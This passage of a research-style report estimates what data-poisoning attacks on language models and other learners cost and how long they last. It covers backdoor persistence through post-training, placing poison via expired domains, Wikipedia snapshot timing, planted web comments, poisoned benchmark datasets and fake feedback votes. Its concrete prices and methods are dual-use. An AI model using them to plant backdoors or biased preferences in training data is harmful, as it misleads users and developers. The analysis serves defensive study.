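where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts a = 2. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is nearly flat, so moving the weights by a small amount proportional to ε raises the error only by an amount proportional to ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data.

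If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, a dataset ten times larger divides the poisoned fraction ε by ten and the damage by 10^a. A saboteur has to plant about ten times as many documents to do the same damage, so this kind of attack becomes more expensive as training sets grow, even if backdoors do not.

### What survives post-training

Poison planted before pretraining has to survive post-training to affect any customer. The 72-model experiment did not test whether it does, and the paper reporting it says that it does not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

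Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives later training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. At 0.1 per cent poison, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One trigger could make models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt. Another made the larger models reveal more of their confidential instructions than clean models did under a hand-written attack. Models also still favoured certain products and false facts. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist.

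That was the only one of the four attacks whose target behaviour post-training directly addressed, because the developers' examples included safe responses to harmful requests. A small experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also suggests that training directly against a planted behaviour can weaken it. Models that switched to German after a trigger were trained on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent, and in the open model similar training reduced it almost to zero. But these examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would have to guess which examples to write, and few developers are likely to include training against an unjustified preference for one brand of running shoe.

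Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. The attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. In the 72-model experiment, 420,000 tokens were enough and about 170,000 were not. It is encouraging that the results agree even though the two studies used different datasets and poisoned documents of different lengths, but they cover only the simplest attack.

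The evidence on whether backdoors in agents last is mixed. The file-path backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* barely changed through three stages of clean post-training, with success rates of 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 per cent. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three finished coding models, which a developer might download and train further. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results, then left it at 7, 20 and 8 per cent, but with only 100 test prompts, the one-point changes are too small to be meaningful.

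The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one attempt per prompt instead of 32. Still, the second study shows that one kind of update can remove most of a backdoor while another removes almost none of what remains.

### How the effect fades in later updates

After release, a model may go through many more rounds of training on clean data. In the near-constant study's language-switching experiment, the researchers stopped adding poison and continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. The attack's success rate fell slowly. In one test it declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on poisoned data and then on clean data, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000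 clean examples.

How the attacker distributed the poison also affected how fast its effect faded. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data all produced success rates near 100 per cent at first, but the rates then fell at different speeds. One mixture's rate fell faster than another's early on but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about which mixtures have the longest-lasting effect.

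Clean training after an early attack weakens the backdoor, but it may also help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. Shortly after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which could alert a developer. Further clean training quickly removed these mistaken responses, while the response to the real trigger declined much more slowly.

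A short calculation explains why some backdoors fade and others don't. A training step on clean data moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on that data. If g_c and g_b are the gradients of the clean error and the backdoor error, meaning the directions in which each increases fastest, a small step of size η changes the backdoor error by about

−η·(g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training erases the backdoor, and if they are unrelated, clean training has little effect on it.

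In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) used this idea to design backdoors that last, and tested them on three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. After one round of clean fine-tuning, a conventional backdoor kept 70 per cent of its original success rate in one model, about 5 per cent in another and none in the third. The new version kept 99 to 100 per cent in all three, even after further training on programming and mathematics. In the model where the conventional backdoor kept 70 per cent, its gradient was slightly aligned with the clean one, so the calculation above should have predicted no fading. But that calculation is only an approximation for small steps, and training involves many of them.

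Developers often mix old training examples into new ones so that the model doesn't forget earlier skills. This practice, called replay, can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues found that their backdoor's success rate dropped to 67 per cent without replay but stayed at 100 per cent with it, even though the replayed examples were clean. They had tied the backdoor to a particular skill, so replay preserved it along with the skill.

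These long-lasting backdoors require an attacker who controls the model before its release, as does a method by Zhan and colleagues that raised backdoor survival after fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent in one model. People who can only publish web pages or press feedback buttons have much less opportunity to make such fine adjustments, so conventional backdoors are probably a better guide to what they can achieve.

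How long the effect lasts also depends on whether the developer updates an existing model or trains a new one. A new model does not start from the old one's weights, so it does not inherit the effect directly. But if its training set includes an archive that still contains the planted pages, they can poison the new model too, at no further cost to the attacker.

### What it costs to keep the effect alive

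Suppose that each update removes a fraction d of the effect, and that the effect is proportional to the number of poisoned examples. An attacker who began with n examples then has the equivalent of (1 − d)·n left, and needs d·n new ones to restore the original strength. With c and p as in the profit formula, the upkeep cost is

upkeep per update = c·d·n/p

The shoe seller needs 200 examples. If a monthly update removes 30 per cent of the effect, the seller has to replace 60 of them. At the same price and inclusion probability as before, that takes 1,200 placements and costs $600. Six months include five such updates after the first, so upkeep costs $3,000, on top of the $2,000 for the original placements.

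The seller doesn't have to pay for upkeep if the attack fails, provided they can tell that it failed. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected upkeep is then $1,500, and the expected profit falls from $6,000 to $4,500. The table shows other rates of fading.

| Effect removed by each update | Examples to replace | Upkeep per update | Expected profit over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $6,000 |
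| 10% | 20 | $200 | $5,500 |
| 30% | 60 | $600 | $4,500 |
| 100% | 200 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

At these prices, the seller makes a small profit even if an update removes the whole effect. Once the attack has worked, the seller profits from continuing as long as a month's income exceeds a month's upkeep. At 30 per cent fading, income no longer covers upkeep when the inclusion probability drops below 0.75 per cent. Better filters therefore raise an attacker's costs repeatedly if the effect fades, but only once if it doesn't.

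Updating the model more often does not by itself raise these costs much. If a month of clean training removes 30 per cent of the effect, splitting it into weekly updates means that each removes about 8 per cent, and the attacker has to replace about 68 examples a month instead of 60. The number never exceeds 72, however finely the developer divides the month. The costs depend mainly on the total amount of clean training and how strongly it acts on the planted behaviour.

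The experiments suggest that real decay is often not proportional. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had each removed 80 per cent of the remaining effect, the coding model that went from 100 to 20 per cent would have ended at 4 per cent, but it stayed at 20. Where decay is logarithmic, an attacker spends more on maintaining the effect at first and less later.

There also seems to be a threshold, since 100 documents had no effect in the 72-model experiment and 250 worked reliably. Near such a threshold, losing 30 per cent of the poison could eliminate the entire effect. An attacker might therefore plant more than necessary at the start. If the threshold were 250 and 30 per cent of the poison faded with each update, an attack that began with 500 examples would still work after the first update, with 350 left, but would fall just short after the second, with 245.

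The formula also assumes that a new example restores exactly what an old one has lost. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor if they came before the clean data, but not after it. The researchers have no good explanation for this. Replacements might therefore be less effective than the originals, and upkeep would then cost more than the table suggests.

### Attackers who watch and adapt

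The seller in this example decides once a month whether to buy more placements. An attacker could adjust much faster on a system that learns from each new piece of data. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) describes such attacks as a control problem, like steering a car.

In their model, data arrive one item at a time. The attacker sees each item and the current state of the learner, and may alter the item before the learner uses it. At every step the attacker bears a running cost:

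running cost = λ·(distance from the goal) + (cost of altering the data)

The weight λ expresses how much the attacker values the result relative to the expense. The attacker tries to keep the sum of all running costs low, with later costs counting for less. A single large change is often a bad choice because clean data will pull the model back and the attacker will have to make another change.

The attacker doesn't know what data will arrive next but can estimate it from the data so far. A good method is to plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, look at the result and plan again. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard prove that an error in the estimate raises the total penalty the attacker is trying to minimize by an amount at most proportional to the error. In a simplified setting, this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items observed, so observing four times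 as many items halves it.

Their attacker is unrealistically powerful. It can see the model's internal state after every item, knows exactly how the learner updates, and can alter any item. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot can only ask it questions and add data alongside everyone else's. The closest real cases are probably simple systems that react quickly and publicly, such as spam filters and shop rankings.

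A shop's running average of product ratings is an example of this upkeep. Suppose honest customers give a shoe three stars on average, and each new rating has a weight of 1 per cent in the displayed score. To hold the score at 3.2, an attacker who posts five-star ratings must supply one rating in ten for as long as the attack lasts. After the attacker stops, 69 honest ratings are enough to bring the score halfway back to three. Because the attacker needs a share of the incoming ratings, a popular shoe costs more to promote than an unpopular one. The amount of poison needed is different for systems that learn from feedback votes in more complicated ways.

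### A few poisoned updates or a steady stream

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a developer can be certain of recovering. In their model, each update fits the system to a new dataset but is penalized for moving too far from the previous weights. The attacker tries to make the model as inaccurate as possible, and the defender chooses the penalty to prevent this.

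Whether a model recovers from poisoning depends mainly on how many updates the attacker poisons. If that number stays fixed while the system keeps learning, the defender can eventually recover. If the attacker poisons a constant share of all updates, such as one in ten, recovery depends on whether the poison pushes the model consistently in one direction or is noise that averages out to zero.

| Poisoned updates | Strength of each attack | Type of poison | Can the defender guarantee recovery? |
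|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Unlimited | Either | Yes, by checking updates against each other |
| Constant share | Limited | Noise | Yes, by choosing the penalty well |
| Constant share | Unlimited | Noise | No |
| Constant share | Limited or unlimited | Consistent push | No |

The defence for a fixed number of poisoned updates compares each update with the one before, using a score that removes the influence of anything earlier. If the score is suspiciously high, the system discards both updates and restores the model from before them. In a linear version of the problem, Hu and Duan prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned updates and T the total number. With ten poisoned updates, going from 100 updates to 1,000 reduces this limit to a tenth. If the attacker instead poisons a tenth of all updates, K²/T grows from 1 to 10 over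 the same period, so the guarantee stops being useful.

A constant push is hard to defend against because it can look exactly like a real change in the world. If more and more pages praise a certain running shoe, the shoe may have become more popular. A model that ignores all such trends is safe from this attack but also misses the real changes.

In a test on image classifiers, the researchers' method detected all 10 poisoned updates out of 100. A method that replays stored clean examples also withstood these occasional attacks better than one that only limits changes to the weights, but it did worse when nearly every update contained adversarial noise. For Cui and colleagues, replay preserved a hidden backdoor, so developers can't judge whether replay will help without knowing which attack they face.

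The theory covers attacks that reduce accuracy, and its proofs concern much simpler models than chatbots. "No guarantee" means only that the defence must fail in some cases, so an actual attacker could still lose. But the shoe seller, who wants a steady preference for one brand, comes close to the case that Hu and Duan consider impossible to defend against. Expense limits such an attacker, because under the theory they must keep supplying poison for as long as the system learns.

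### More tries for both sides

Continual training gives an attacker repeated chances to poison a model. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At $2,000 per attempt, a success costs $20,000 on average. However, attempts are often not independent. If a filter rejects every page of a certain kind, attempts using those pages will keep failing unless the attacker finds out why and changes the pages.

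Each update also gives the developer another chance to end the attack. Clean data may weaken the planted behaviour, and the developer can compare the new model with the old one, remove suspicious data or return to an earlier version. Suppose that together these have a 5 per cent chance of ending a successful attack at each update. The attack then lasts 20 updates on average. With monthly updates, that is 20 months, and the shoe seller would earn $80,000 at $4,000 a month. If the developer updates and checks the model every five hours, as often as Cursor updates its coding model, the attack lasts about four days and the seller would earn roughly $550.

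## The cost of getting text into web training data

Most experiments on data poisoning begin with the poisoned examples already in the training set. A real attacker has to get them there, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect or filter out. The shoe seller example used assumed figures of 50 cents per placement and a one-in-20 chance of inclusion. Published evidence now allows rough estimates of both for some kinds of web content.

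### Buying the addresses in a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to get data into training sets without guessing what a developer will collect. One way uses image datasets that publishers distribute only as lists of web addresses with captions. Some people download the images years after the list was published, when some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can take over those addresses by buying the expired domains.

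In the ten datasets the team checked, between 0.29 and 6.5 per cent of the images had been on domains that later expired. In 2023, controlling 0.01 per cent of any of these datasets would have cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images at no more than 0.15 cents each. Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000.

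Buying expired domains is only useful to an attacker if people download the dataset afterwards. To find out how often they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving poisoned images. By a cautious count, people downloaded LAION-400M at least 10 times a month and CC-3M, a smaller dataset from 2018, at least 29 times a month.

The researchers also tested whether so few images could affect a model. An attacker who owns a domain can change the images but not the captions, so they picked images whose captions already contained the target word. To make a model classify an unrelated picture as an apple, for example, they put that picture in place of 1,000 images with "apple" in the caption, in their own copy of LAION-400M. Those 1,000 images are 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The trained model misclassified 60 per cent of the chosen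 pictures. A similar attack, meant to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject harmless pictures, worked for 90 per cent.

These percentages are imprecise because the team trained only one model and tested only ten targets of each kind. But the domains for each group of ten cost at most $1,000, or less than $170 per success for the misclassifications and about $110 for the safety filter. In the profit formula, the inclusion probability is close to one for anyone who downloads the whole dataset, and the attacker pays for each domain rather than for each image.

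### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers usually train on Wikipedia's official snapshots rather than on the live site, where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, the English edition made them twice a month, on a published schedule and in a predictable order. A malicious edit made shortly before the article was copied would therefore stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the site an hour later.

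The researchers used records of past edits, without editing any articles themselves, to estimate how often a well-timed change would have reached the snapshot. Under cautious assumptions, the estimate was 6.5 per cent. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller editions are often easier to attack because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable.

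At 6.5 per cent, getting 250 poisoned articles into the English snapshot would take about 3,800 edits. The edits are free, but that many in a short time would be easy to notice, and the team expects editing limits and bans to keep the success rate of a real attack far below 6.5 per cent. Wikipedia is therefore a more plausible target for someone who wants to change what a model says about one obscure subject than for someone who needs hundreds of documents.

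### Fixes and real cases

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six of the datasets now include hashes, digital fingerprints that let downloaders reject any image that has changed. Checking them is optional, and it also rejects many harmless images. In 2023, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three large datasets released after the team first published its findings had no hashes. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots.

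The team also checked whether someone had already used expired domains this way by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. It found one in CC-3M, owned by a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. It found none in LAION-400M, but it could have missed a small attack, because about three quarters of the domains in that dataset had at least one changed image and the team examined only a few thousand of them.

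There is now better evidence that planted text gets into training datasets. Some people who object to AI training run software that feeds worthless material to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces the output of one such program, Nepenthes, which leads crawlers into a maze of computer-generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 of these pages in 2025. The researchers searched for 36 of them in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one. Its text was close to nonsense, but FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

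Faulty code may get through much more easily. The team reproduced the filters of StarCoder2, an open coding model, and 93.6 per cent of the code from Poison Fountain, one of these tools, passed them. These findings show that people already plant text and that some of it reaches public training data. They don't show that the planted text has changed a model's behaviour. The people who run these tools are protesting rather than trying to make money.

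### Following a comment into the training set

A language model's web data comes mostly from broad crawls, so an attacker can't simply buy the right address. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, considers an attacker who posts comments under other people's articles. The team's method, called HALFLIFE, splits the inclusion probability into three parts:

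p = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the previous stage. To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive for comment sections. They then replaced comments in archived copies with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the software that produced Dolma 3, the public training data for the institute's Olmo models. They did not post anything on real websites.

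| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 random pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages, and the whole process lets through 0.13 per cent. The rule-based filters reject, for example, pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. The language filter keeps pages in English, and the quality filter estimates how useful a page is for training.

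These filters all assess whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed the filters about as often as pages with their original comments (5.5 and 7.2 per cent). The team also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

An attacker therefore gains little from polishing the text and probably more from choosing the right pages. If an attacker posts only on English pages and the language filter lets all of them through, the chance that a posted comment is included rises from 4 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, assuming the other rates stay the same.

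The researchers point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is correct but a little misleading, because an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that has a comment section to reach 0.13 per cent.

The estimate may also be too high. In one of the team's counts, only 23 per cent of the pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. Moderators and spam filters may delete a comment before any crawler arrives, which the researchers couldn't measure without posting on real sites. Commercial developers use their own crawlers and filters, so their inclusion rates could be higher or lower.

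### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Advertising would not get the shoe seller's text into the training data, although it would be more convenient, because the seller could buy space openly on thousands of websites without fake accounts. HALFLIFE examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and didn't find a single text advertisement. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do.

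The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Some slots added text to the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. The inclusion probability was therefore zero, so buying these ads would not help an attacker at any price. The test left out sponsored articles, which publishers place on the page like any other article. Those might well reach a training set, though presumably at a much higher price than a comment.

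Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before they train on them. The team tested whether several kinds of poison survived this rewriting, using pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of the rewritten pages. Strings of random characters, used to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in only 1.2 per cent. A trigger phrase meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7 per cent, although the harmful answers themselves usually remained.

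If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need about one and a half times as many placements to spread an opinion, and more than 80 times as many to plant a gibberish backdoor. Rewriting is therefore most effective against the backdoors that need the least poison, and does little to stop someone spreading an opinion, such as a shoe seller promoting its shoes.

### What the comments would cost

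The gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents, so with an inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent, the attacker has to try about 186,000 random pages. Nearly 97 per cent of those pages have no comments, and a program can skip them at very little cost. If the attacker tries only pages with comments, the inclusion probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, and 6,300 pages are enough. The attacker posts about 6,300 comments in both cases.

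The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* gives the market price of fake social media comments as €10 for 200, or 5 cents each. The figure comes from Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, who bought fake activity on social networks to test how well the companies would detect it. At that price, 6,300 comments cost about €320. If each of the 186,000 random pages cost the same as a comment, the total would be €9,300.

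This price is only a rough guide, because it applies to networks such as Facebook and YouTube, where sellers already have large stocks of fake accounts, rather than to comment forms on thousands of separate websites. Posting on those websites might be cheaper where no account is needed, or more expensive where spam filters are good. The differences between sites may matter less than one would expect, since 85 per cent of pages with comments use the same software, WordPress, and an attacker could spread the cost of one posting program over most of them.

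Prices on social media vary a lot as well. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) paid €121 and received 17,442 comments under advertisements, an average of 0.7 cents each. The average was this low partly because sellers delivered more than three times as many Instagram comments as the team had ordered. No comments appeared on TikTok.

A comment also has to stay online until a crawler visits. In the same experiments, 84 per cent of the fake activity on ordinary Instagram posts was still there after four weeks, but only 43 per cent on X. If websites deleted nine out of ten planted comments before the crawl, the cost of getting 250 included would rise from €320 to €3,200.

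Even without such losses, each comment in the training set costs the attacker about €1.26, several hundred times as much as an image on an expired domain. The difference is mostly because the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use, and so also pays for comments on pages that are left out.

### How many comments it takes to change an opinion

The figure of 250 may be much too low for comments. The poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. A comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text is what matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set instead of 250. The inclusion rate might also be lower than the HALFLIFE team measured, because they used fluent English rather than gibberish.

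That team's own training experiments are closer to what the shoe seller wants. The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, with about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in short questions and answers that always favoured one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They tested each model on 20 new comparisons per pair, checking whether it assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the company the poison favoured or to the same answer with the names swapped.

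Without poison, the largest model preferred the planted side in 52.5 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. The lowest dose raised this to 63.7 per cent and the highest to 71.5 per cent. For a model of this size, even the lowest dose is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments.

The same calculation for the other models gives some idea of whether the number of planted comments or their share of the data matters more.

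| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Approximate number of comments | Shift towards planted side, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 520 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 5,200 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 5,700 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 10,400 | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 12,000 | 16.0 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 52,000 | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 57,000 | 17.6 |

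The shift follows the number of comments fairly closely. About 5,500 comments shifted the smallest model and one 11 times its size by similar amounts, although the larger model had seen 11 times as much ordinary text, presumably including many more genuine remarks about cars and aircraft. This is some evidence that changing a model's opinion, like planting a backdoor, takes a similar number of examples however large the training set is. It is not conclusive, because the larger models learn faster, which may hide the effect of the extra clean data. The models were also very small by commercial standards.

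Post-training each model on clean examples of good answers removed most of the shift. At the highest dose, the smallest model's shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, and the largest model's fell from 19.0 to 2.6. At the lowest dose, the largest model's shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. With so few test questions, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

The form of the text mattered too. These results come from comments formatted as chat transcripts, with user and assistant labels, which a filter could easily recognise. When the team removed the labels, which made the poison look more like human writing, the highest dose was just as effective before post-training but had almost no effect afterwards in the two largest models.

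This suggests that the shoe seller's planted preference might not survive post-training, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a planted preference for one product did. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the disagreement. It remains unclear whether a planted preference would survive the much longer post-training of a commercial chatbot.

The table below shows how much the cost depends on the poison count, assuming each comment costs 5 cents to post and 4 per cent of posted comments reach the training set.

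| Assumption about the poison needed | Comments in training set | Comments posted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 comments are enough | 250 | 6,300 | €320 |
| As many tokens as in the gibberish attack | 8,400 | 212,000 | €10,600 |
| As many comments as in the 1.3-billion-parameter model's lowest dose | 10,400 | 263,000 | €13,100 |
| The same 0.001% share of a 10-trillion-token training set | 2 million | 51 million | €2.5 million |

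With the seller's other figures unchanged, $8,000 is available for placements. If the attack takes 263,000 comments, the seller breaks even at about 3 cents each. The attack would lose money at 5 cents per comment and make a profit at the 0.7 cents that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid. But this assumes an income of $4,000 a month. If the chatbot chooses the seller's brand in only two or three more of every hundred comparisons, the real income could be far lower, and the attack might not make a profit even with very cheap comments.

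### Offering developers a poisoned dataset

An attacker can also publish a complete training dataset and wait for developers to choose it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines how to make such a dataset attractive. Developers compete for high scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The BenchDoor attack uses data that both raises a model's score on a benchmark and plants a backdoor in the model.

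The team tried this on two open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The three tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and responding helpfully to harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In the tweet task, the backdoor made a model label texts about AI as negative, regardless of their content. Each task had five scenarios. In some, the attacker supplied only training data. In others, the attacker controlled the benchmark and the developer improperly trained on its test questions, either directly or after another model had reworded them.

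The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of model, task and scenario, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100 per cent of new inputs. When the attacker supplied only training data and the benchmark was honest, scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points. In the tweet task, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 were enough for the backdoor to work at least 99 per cent of the time, provided the attacker controlled the training data.

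Rewording had much the same effect as in the HALFLIFE experiments. It almost always removed rare words and invisible characters, so they would be useless as triggers. A trigger that was part of the subject matter, such as any mention of AI, nearly always survived.

It is less certain that developers would adopt a poisoned dataset. Wu and colleagues measured the gain in score but not whether it would lead anyone to adopt the dataset, and they ran each combination only once. On honest benchmarks, the poison didn't cause the gain, and adding more of it made the gain smaller, so a clean version of the same dataset would probably have been at least as attractive. An attacker would have to compete with honest publishers whose data may be just as good, and developers may prefer a publisher they know.

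The costs are also different from those of planting comments. All the poisoned examples enter the training set together or not at all, so the term c·n/p drops out of the profit formula. If a is the average number of developers who adopt the dataset, and each adoption is worth the same, then

profit = a·q·r·T − F − L

Most of the expense is now in F, the fixed cost of making a dataset good enough for developers to want. Suppose this costs the shoe seller $20,000 and the expected loss from detection is still $1,000. Each adoption brings in $12,000 on average, so the seller needs 1.75 adoptions to break even. Any further adoptions are almost pure profit. The expected loss may be higher than for comments, however, because a dataset has a publisher whom a victim can try to trace. Buying an expired domain avoids much of the fixed cost, because someone else has already built the dataset and persuaded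 developers to use it.

The kind of dataset also affects how well poisoning works. The main experiments used examples of answers for the model to imitate. When the researchers instead poisoned a tenth of a preference dataset, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor worked only 30 per cent of the time in one model and 7 per cent in another. Both models had learned to rank nearly all the poisoned pairs as the attacker wanted, but this only partly carried over to the answers they wrote.

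## The cost of poisoning through feedback and fake accounts

A thumbs-up vote reaches the training data much more directly than a comment on a web page. The developer stores the vote with the answer it rates and intends to use it for training, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which pages a crawler will visit. But the attacker needs accounts to vote with, and usually cannot write the answers the model will learn from.

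### How feedback becomes training data

Many recommenders find customers with similar past ratings and suggest to each what the others liked. An attacker who wants to promote a shoe can create fake accounts that rate popular products much as real customers do and also give the shoe five stars. The recommender then matches these accounts with real customers of similar taste and suggests the shoe to those customers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) say in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that individual sellers typically carry out this kind of attack, while competing platforms are often behind attempts to spoil all of a service's recommendations.

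A spam filter gains an example of legitimate mail whenever a user marks a message as "not spam".

Chatbot developers can train on votes in several ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the chatbot for answers that this model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no such model. It trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers, making those marked good more likely and those marked bad less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up buttons because users normally see and rate one answer at a time.

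Coding assistants can learn even if nobody presses a feedback button. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In a simplified version of their scheme, the model gains 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If a is the chance of acceptance, then

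expected reward = 0.75·a − 0.25·(1 − a) = a − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Someone who deliberately accepts bad suggestions makes similar suggestions look more worthwhile than they are.

In March 2026, GitHub announced that it would train its AI models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Business customers are exempt. The data includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and the suggestions that users accept or modify. A modified suggestion contains the user's own text, so it gives an attacker more control than a vote does. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that the company does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but may use snippets that Copilot processes while someone is working in a private repository.

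### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Spammers have attacked Gmail's spam filter through the corrections it takes from users. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that Google's anti-abuse staff saw some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They saw at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

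A simple word-counting filter shows why such campaigns have to be large. Suppose the word "pills" appears in 300 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones, which makes it 30 times as common in spam. If attackers falsely report 200 more messages containing the word as legitimate, it appears in 210 of 1,200 legitimate messages and is only 1.7 times as common in spam. With a million legitimate messages instead of 1,000, the same shift takes 200,000 false reports.

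Gmail is harder to mislead than this, because Google combines several classifiers with a reputation system and other checks. Bursztein does not report whether any of the four campaigns let more spam through, or what they cost. The spammers presumably expected a return, but four attempts in a few months may also mean that no campaign had a lasting effect.

Attackers can also use feedback to harm someone else. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Volunteers like these use their own accounts, so they don't need to buy fake ones.

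### What fast updates do to waiting and testing

Bursztein advises services to reveal as little as possible to people who probe their filters, and to delay what they do reveal. A company that retrains on user feedback several times a day gives up much of that delay.

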